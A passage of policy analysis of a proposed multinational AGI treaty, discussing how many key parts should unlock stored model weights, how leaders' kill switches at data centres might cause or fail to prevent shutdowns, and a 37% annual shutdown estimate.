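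The number of key parts needed to unlock a stored copy of the weights has to fit this rule. If all three are needed, Finland can prevent a restart for as long as it likes, whatever the treaty allows. If any two are enough, Canada and South Korea can restart after the 14 days. But they could also break the treaty and restart on the second day, so the joint inspectors would have to be at each site during the shutdown.

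Forethought's proposal relies on kill switches at the data centres to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the switches. The draft treaty doesn't mention them, and the proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could shut down every site. If one leader could, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 37% chance of a full shutdown that year.

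The switches might also fail if a government seized the chips, which is the case they are meant for. Half the chips would be in the United States, and the US government could try to disconnect the switches first.
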